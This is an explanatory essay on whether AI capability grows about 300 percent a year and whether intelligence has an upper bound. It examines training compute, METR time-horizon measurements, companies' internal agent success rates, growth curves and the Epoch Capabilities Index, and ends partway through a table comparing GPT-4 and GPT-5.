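# Can AI capability keep growing by about 300 percent a year, and does intelligence have an upper bound?

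## What do "300 percent a year" and "no upper bound" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating, writing programs or proving theorems. Most of the systems behind the recent excitement are large language models. A developer trains one by feeding it an enormous amount of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. These models have improved a great deal in ten years, and people describing the improvement often make two claims: that AI capability grows by about 300 percent a year, and that intelligence has no upper bound.

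Capability here means what an AI system can do, as shown by its performance on stated tasks. Intelligence is the broader ability to reach goals or solve problems across many kinds of task. Fast growth does not imply the absence of an upper bound, or vice versa. A quantity with a distant bound can grow fast for decades before the bound matters, and one with no bound can stop growing next year if, for example, funding runs out.

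### A factor of four

A quantity that grows by 300 percent in a year gains three times its starting value, so it ends the year four times as large. This is easily mistaken for tripling, which is growth of only 200 percent, and the error grows each year. Over ten years, quadrupling annually multiplies a quantity by about a million (4^10 = 1,048,576), while tripling multiplies it by about 59,000.

Four is two doublings, so growth of 300 percent a year is the same thing as a doubling every six months. In general, a quantity that doubles every d months grows each year by a factor of

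g = 2^(12/d)

since a year has room for 12/d doublings. The percentage is then 100 × (g − 1). With d = 6, g is 4. A doubling time of 18 months, which people often quote for computer chips under the name of Moore's law, gives about 1.59, or 59 percent a year. The percentage is touchy: if the doubling time slips from six months to seven, growth drops from 300 percent to about 228.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The price of the same job could fall this much even if the best system's capabilities didn't change at all.

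### Who says 300 percent?

No speaker or laboratory seems to have made both claims in a single first-hand statement. The closest pairing comes from a critical opinion piece in The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), which attributes to the industry the belief that scale is all you need and an unspoken assumption that intelligence is all you need. The second belief is about how much intelligence can achieve, not whether it has an upper bound.

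The growth rate alone has a prominent source. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors on 30 April 2025 that "model capabilities are doubling in performance every six months", according to the transcript from Microsoft (2025). He attributed the doubling to several scaling laws compounding on one another. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. He named no test that could be used to check the doubling, and he made no claim about an upper bound in his prepared remarks.

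Researchers have measured growth of about 300 percent a year in one input to AI, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan's podcast interview published in October 2024, Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch AI, said that training compute was growing nearly fourfold a year. He said AI's outputs were harder to quantify, and pointed to image generators that had gone from vague blobs to photorealism in four years. Genewein and colleagues give the same fourfold yearly rate for the largest training runs over the past decade.

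Developers often don't publish their compute figures, so Epoch AI has to estimate them. For Google's Gemini Ultra, its researchers made one estimate from the number of chips Google probably had and the likely length of the training run, and another from the compute that earlier models had needed to reach similar test scores. The two estimates roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, though Sevilla warned that the figure could be off by a factor of five. An error of that size equals more than a year of growth. But at one end of a ten-year record, it would only change the yearly growth factor from 4 to somewhere between 3.4 and 4.7, so the trend is much more certain than any single estimate.

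Raw compute doesn't capture the better ways researchers find to use it. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Sevilla estimated that, for language models, the compute needed falls about threefold a year. He gave the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researcher Andrej Karpathy guessed that it had cost around $100,000 to train, and five years later he trained an equivalent for about $700. That is a fall in cost of roughly 2.7-fold a year, which includes the effect of cheaper chips.

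*Effective compute* is raw compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about tenfold a year, after rounding down, and stress that the uncertainties in the separate factors compound. Tenfold growth is an increase of 900 percent, while the 300 percent figure is right only for raw compute, so even someone who thinks capability grows exactly as fast as the inputs has to say which input they mean.

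Two output measures matter most. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right, so it can't pass 100. A *time horizon* is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum.

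### From compute to capability

Part of the trouble is that "performance" means operations per second for a chip, but for a model it means how well the model does on tasks. Someone who compares AI with Moore's law can switch between the two meanings without noticing.

Nadella's term for what was doubling changed between speeches. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2024, Nadella (2024) recalled that performance had doubled every 18 months under Moore's law, and said that with AI it now doubled about every six. In the headline of *Microsoft Ignite*, a news report on the speech, Computer Weekly wrote that "AI capabilities" were doubling. In Bangalore two months later, Nadella (2025) used the word "capacity" and attributed the faster doubling to graphics chips and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which makes it efficient to spread training across many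 chips. On the April earnings call, he said "capabilities". The compute trend is the most likely source of his number, since the rate matches and his Bangalore explanation was about hardware, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

People who fear AI make the same inference as people who sell it. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists improvements in data, algorithms and the software around models, calls them compounding factors, and concludes that dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than through scaling alone.

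There is some basis for this step. Sevilla called the scale of a model one of the best predictors of its performance, and training compute the best way to quantify scale. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, the speaker went further and said, "Intelligence is now a function of compute." Even if that is true, intelligence need not grow in proportion to compute. The same speaker described the progress as "log linear", which ordinarily means that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds a fixed amount to the result. If the result is a test score, fourfold growth in compute every year adds the same number of points every year, which is steady progress but nothing like 300 percent annual growth.

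Genewein and colleagues argue that if each new step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in capability. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think the truth could lie anywhere between these two cases. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) requires any claim about runaway growth in AI to first specify a quantity and then say how it will accelerate. The claim that AI capability grows by 300 percent does not specify what quantity is growing.

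### Four shapes of growth

Growth of 300 percent a year is exponential, which means the quantity grows by the same factor each year. The percentage stays constant while the yearly additions get larger, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each year.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, as when bacteria in a dish run short of food. Its equation is dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In the table, each curve starts at 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 and the same initial growth rate as the exponential.

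| Year | Linear (adds 3 a year) | Exponential (times 4 a year) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

The logistic curve stays within 6 percent of the exponential for three years, but by year ten the two differ by a factor of about a thousand. Hardly any measurement of AI is precise enough to detect a 6 percent difference (the compute estimate for Gemini Ultra could be wrong by a factor of five), so we can't tell from a record of fast growth alone whether there is a ceiling ahead.

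Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity does. In a simple version, dx/dt = k·x², the solution is x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t), where x₀ is the starting value. The denominator reaches zero at a definite date, when x becomes infinite. A hyperbolic curve that starts at 1 and reaches 4 after a year would hit infinity four months later. Nothing physical does this. Hyperbolic growth matters here because of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility seriously but call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions in any finite system to bend the curve into an S long before the infinite point, but they say it is unknown when that bending would begin.

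### What "no upper bound" can mean

An upper bound is a value that a quantity never exceeds, though the quantity need not reach it. People who say intelligence has no upper bound may mean any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

The most modest meaning of "no upper bound" is that human ability is not the ceiling. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible. AI surpassed people at some single tasks years ago, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. Genewein and colleagues think general intelligence is unlikely to plateau at or near the human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Their reasons are that an operator can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run it faster on a faster computer, and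 give it far more working memory than a brain has.

A bolder claim is that no ceiling is *near*, so progress can continue for years before anything stops it. This forecast depends on chips, electricity, data and money as much as on intelligence. Even if Legg is right that machines can pass humans, they could soon reach a ceiling somewhat above the human level. Genewein and colleagues allow that growth may continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, but also that today's methods may reach their natural limits by then.

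"No upper bound" may also mean that physics sets no limit on intelligence, a claim Genewein and colleagues reject. In any thinking machine, signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information requires energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

The most extreme claim is that intelligence has no ceiling even in theory, for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. Whether that is true depends on how intelligence is defined. One formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. This measure has a ceiling, which an idealised agent called AIXI reaches by definition, although no computer could ever run AIXI. A measure without a maximum would give a different answer, and physical limits could still stop any real machine well short of what is mathematically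 possible.

Evidence for the modest claim does not support the extreme one, though the phrase "no upper bound" makes the two easy to confuse. For example, a program beating a Go champion does not show that intelligence is boundless.

Some people take neither side. In 2017 a conference of AI researchers and others at Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for the development of AI. One of them, the Capability Caution Principle, states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Read literally, this applies both to the assumption that AI will stall at the human level and to the assumption that it will never stall.

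*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, restated the principle less neutrally, as the view that it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits" until evidence shows otherwise. This is defensible as advice on preparation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told Conn that it resembles cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case and lose little if it never comes. But assuming no limit for planning purposes is not evidence that no limit exists. Preparing for the maximum also has drawbacks. Dan Weld of the University of Washington told Conn that he agreed with the principle as a matter of scientific caution, but it bothered him because he thought worry about superhuman AI would draw attention from job losses and from terrorists who might use ordinary AI.

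## Which measures of AI have grown fourfold a year?

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, but it is an input. Among measures of what AI systems can do, the time horizon comes closest to that rate. It grew about 3.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and has grown faster recently. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in 2025, and its chart of time horizons is now perhaps the best-known evidence of exponential progress in AI. But most of the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained programming problems. On the everyday research that OpenAI and Google give their own systems, the horizon for reliable work seems to be much shorter and may be growing much more slowly.

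### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering and machine learning. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing code for graphics chips to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A program scores every task.

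The human times come from skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks because they had no human times for them.

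Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and read the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task allowed partial scores, the pass mark was roughly the human professionals' score.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

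Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and the fit chooses h and β to match the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls with length. (This is a logistic curve too, but it describes success against task length, not growth over time.)

On the same curve, the 80 percent horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β), because σ(z) reaches 0.8 at z = 1.39. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. A fivefold gap means a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a one-hour 50 percent horizon would complete 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, a little over a third of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall gradually as tasks got longer, with no sudden drop at one hour.

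Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6 that includes fourfold growth. The 80 percent horizon had nearly the same doubling time, 204 days.

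The hours in a time horizon refer to how long a task takes a human. People often misread them as how long an AI can work independently, a mistake that one of the measure's main authors stressed in a January 2026 post on its limitations (METR, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a human two hours.

### How the start date changes the answer

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and calculated the doubling time from several starting points. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives a later doubling time of four months. The summary attributes this to METR's original chart, but the original paper reported seven months, so the four-month figure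 probably reflects newer models.

| Period | Measurements | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 3.4 |
| Since 2019 | Version 1.1, with older estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.0 | 165 days | 4.6 |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.0 | 109 days | 10 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 |
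| Not stated | Newsroom America | about 4 months | 8 |

The three version 1.1 rows describe largely the same models. If progress sped up around 2024, a trend line that starts in 2019 averages in the slower years and understates the current pace. A line that starts in 2024 reflects the current pace but is fitted to a dozen models at most, and METR published no confidence interval for it.

The two growth rates lead to very different projections. In version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Growth by a factor of 3.6 a year would raise that to about 250 hours after three years, or a month and a half of full-time work. At a factor of 17 a year, it would reach around 26,000 hours, or 13 working years.

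Some of the acceleration is probably real. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). For the version 1.1 trend since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and even 161 days means 4.8-fold growth a year. So on METR's tasks, "300 percent a year" is about right for the whole period since 2019 and too low for recent years. The factor of 17 is much less certain because it comes from the shortest window and the fewest models.

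The choice of starting point matters again in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR staff examined the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about two times, though Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version, so outsiders can't verify the estimate.

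### How much the measure can bear

Measuring time horizons reliably requires enough tasks near the limit of what models can do, and METR has had few of them. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to four, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

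Changing the tasks also changes the results for models that haven't changed. When METR moved to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Because recent models' horizons rose and older ones' fell, estimated growth since 2023 went from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

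Time-horizon estimates are least certain for the most capable models. METR estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, a factor of 13, which equals nearly two years of fourfold annual growth. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed too few for METR to tell how much further its ability went.

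The chart is a poor guide over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* compares GPT-4, from March 2023, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. The essay describes the later model as obviously more capable, yet the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. The chart also has gaps, because METR lacks the staff to test every model and, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, may skip some releases.

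In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. This matters little for the trend, because a 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

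The doubling time has held up better under reanalysis than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. METR had treated those times as exact and ignored failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

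If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the trend line shifts without changing slope. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out. Suppose the times for one-minute tasks are right but an ordinary professional would need twice the recorded time on eight-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between. The yearly growth factor would then be about 3.9 instead of 3.4. Such a bias could explain the gap between METR's long-run figure and fourfold growth, but it wouldn't overturn the finding that growth on these tasks is exponential.

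### Tasks that a program can't score

METR's newest results address a different doubt, about the kind of task tested (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with open-ended tasks that need judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where judgment mattered.

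In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR to use in testing AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Nobody can express this improvement as a percentage per year, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

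In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works best where software can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's original suite consists entirely of automatically scored tasks, so it tests models on the kind of work where training should produce the fastest gains.

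### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's latest figures on how its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer, perform on real research tasks from employees. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours.

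Those gains are large for seven months, but far short of what someone would expect after reading about 12-hour horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Naam (2026) compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with forecasts based on benchmarks. He took models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converted them into METR-style horizons at 80 percent success. For the same models, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

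Naam also estimated an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer comparison because they compare each model with itself. They still include any error in the conversion, because METR had not measured those horizons and Naam inferred them from another score.

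The size of the gap matters less for the growth rate than whether it is widening. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, they would lag by about two and a half years at fourfold annual growth (4^2.5 = 32) but grow at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This fits his broader scepticism about AI that speeds up its own development, which he discusses in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

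OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check with METR's formula. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, the formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes | about 5 |
| 80 percent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes | about 1.6 |

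The October value at 80 percent is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. But each curve passes through only two points, and the 80 percent values are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the data, so a small change in the success rates would change them a lot. At 50 percent success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work may have grown fourfold a year or faster, while at 80 percent its growth fell far short of that rate. On METR's suite, the two horizons had grown at almost the same rate.

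This pattern arose because success came to depend less on task length. In March, doubling a task's length nearly halved the success rate, but in October it cut the rate by only about a quarter. This may be because more of the remaining failures have causes other than length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. If so, improvements in handling long tasks will do little to extend the 80 percent horizon.

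OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this explanation. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference and serving software, which runs finished models for users. A single horizon for "research" averages over these differences.

OpenAI staff's use of agents has grown faster than any of the success rates. TechRadar reports that the median researcher spent $1,500 a day on them in September and $2,400 a day in October. That monthly increase, sustained for a year, would multiply spending by about 280, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from one month. Higher spending on agents also doesn't show that each one is more capable.

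### Why the two sets of tasks differ

Much of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times professionals who know the field but have no background on the specific task. To measure the effect of that background, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long a task would take their own experienced staff, their horizons should be 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's for this reason alone. Accounting for this would reduce Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to between twofold and eightfold.

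Impossible tasks could account for more. METR takes most task lengths from successful human attempts, so those tasks are known to be possible, but nobody has shown this for researchers' everyday requests. Suppose one request in ten is impossible or too vague to satisfy. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, a model must then succeed on 89 percent of the possible ones. With the β of 0.86 from above, this more than halves its 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent are impossible, the horizon falls to a fifth of its original length, and at 20 percent it drops to zero, however good the model is. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. He also discusses the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

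Work in a company is also messier. Lee notes that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such factors, including whether a task was novel and whether its environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. This is the best evidence that the exponential trend extends beyond tidy problems, but it is limited because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score.

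OpenAI's figures may understate progress for another reason. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. People who learn that an agent can handle routine work will give it harder tasks, so the success rate stays low while the agent's ability rises. METR avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed between versions.

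Results also depend on how a measure treats human help. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher may be delighted with a day's work that needed one correction, but a measure of unaided success counts it as a failure.

The companies' figures are better evidence than METR's of how much research a company can hand over to AI, because they describe the actual work. METR's series is much better for estimating a growth rate, because it covers more than six years, while OpenAI's comparison covers seven months and a changing mix of tasks. The evidence for fourfold growth is therefore good for well-specified, checkable work at a 50 percent success rate, and weak for reliable performance on everything else.

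### Why a good fit can't date its own end

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They acknowledged that the trend could change before then. Six years of close fit don't rule out such a change, because a logistic curve looks exponential until it nears its ceiling.

If a logistic curve starts at fourfold growth, its yearly pace is 4^(1−s), where s is the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the pace is 3.9. At a tenth of the ceiling it is still about 3.5. The slowdown then comes quickly:

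| Years after reaching 10 percent | Share of the ceiling | Yearly pace at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 31% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 97% | 1.05 |

A quantity that follows a logistic curve and initially grows fourfold a year takes about three years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its upper limit. If s is the fraction of the limit reached, the ratio s/(1 − s) grows fourfold every year. It must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln 81 / ln 4 ≈ 3.2 years.

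METR could not detect the early part of this slowdown from its measurements. Growing fourfold a year means doubling every 182 days, and at a tenth of the ceiling the doubling time would be 203 days. Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval of 166 to 240 days contains both. The doubling time would not pass 240 days until the quantity had reached about a quarter of its ceiling, and by then it would be less than two years from 80 percent. In practice detection would take longer, because a line fitted to six years of data averages the latest models with all the earlier ones.

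ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust makes the past trend more certain, but more careful statistics on that trend can't be used to find the ceiling.

Recent acceleration isn't evidence of a distant ceiling either. The record may consist of several S-shaped curves on top of one another, each from a new method whose gains are large at first and then shrink. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could be one such method. The combined curve gets steeper while a method like this is new, and it can flatten soon afterward.

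The chart could also flatten while AI keeps improving. The tasks in METR's first suite took people at most 30 hours, and METR says that version 1.1 has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. Once a model can do nearly all of them, the suite can't measure how much better the next one is. To predict when growth will really end, forecasters need to know what produces it and how long the money, chips and new ideas can last.

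## Can capability have a percentage growth rate at all?

A time horizon can grow by 300 percent because it is a length of time, and four hours is four times as long as one hour. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to be four times as capable. Percentage growth makes sense only for some kinds of numbers, and the best-known overall score for AI models isn't one of them.

### Numbers that allow percentages

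The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Apart from scales whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three types.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch others, and any other increasing series of numbers would give the same ranking. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

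On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero point is a convention. The formula x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, converts one such scale into another.

A *ratio* scale has a true zero, the point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Length, mass and the number of people in a room are on ratio scales. Only the unit is arbitrary, so conversions take the form x′ = ax.

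"300 percent more" describes a ratio, and adding b to both numbers changes their ratio. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of a television weatherman who called a day of 40 degrees Fahrenheit twice as warm as a day of 20. In Celsius those temperatures are 4.4 and −6.7, and 4.4 is not twice −6.7. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the warmer day was about 4 percent warmer. Accordingly, a version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists "percent variation" under ratio scales only.

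Statisticians have argued about these categories for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using them to guide the design of statistical software. But the weatherman's mistake is in his arithmetic, so it is a mistake whether or not their objection is right.

### A score with no true zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put AI models on one scale. A single benchmark is bad for comparing models released years apart, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score close to 100 percent on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

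The method predicts each score with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, trying to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones.

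The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Stretching the scale also leaves them unchanged if the slopes shrink to match. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of a point. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. For the public index, Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, simply because this puts the numbers in a convenient range. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves".

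No ECI score represents a complete lack of ability, and the ECI has no maximum. This is because the index uses an S-shaped curve, on which the predicted benchmark score reaches 0 percent only when C is minus infinity and 100 percent only when C is plus infinity. The missing maximum is therefore not evidence that intelligence has no upper bound. An index of spelling ability built the same way would have no maximum either.

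Epoch AI designed the ECI to measure differences, so a rise from 100 to 110 is meant to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch analysis gave about 15.

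Even the equal steps depend on which S-shaped curve the method assumes, because a different one would space the models differently while keeping them in almost the same order. In the method's favour, the formula predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But this tests the curve only in combination with the assumption that one number describes a model, which is false in some cases. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which Greg Burnham needed a second number, which he called "Claudiness", to describe this pattern.

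### One advance, five growth rates

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 2.4 years apart. The yearly growth factor between them is the later value divided by the earlier one, raised to the power 1/2.4. The result depends almost entirely on the scale:

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 7.5% |
| Original scale of Ho and colleagues | 1.60 | 2.65 | 23% |
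| ECI minus 100 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 31% |
| ECI minus 125.3 | 0.89 | 24.7 | 300% |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon, in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | about 450% |

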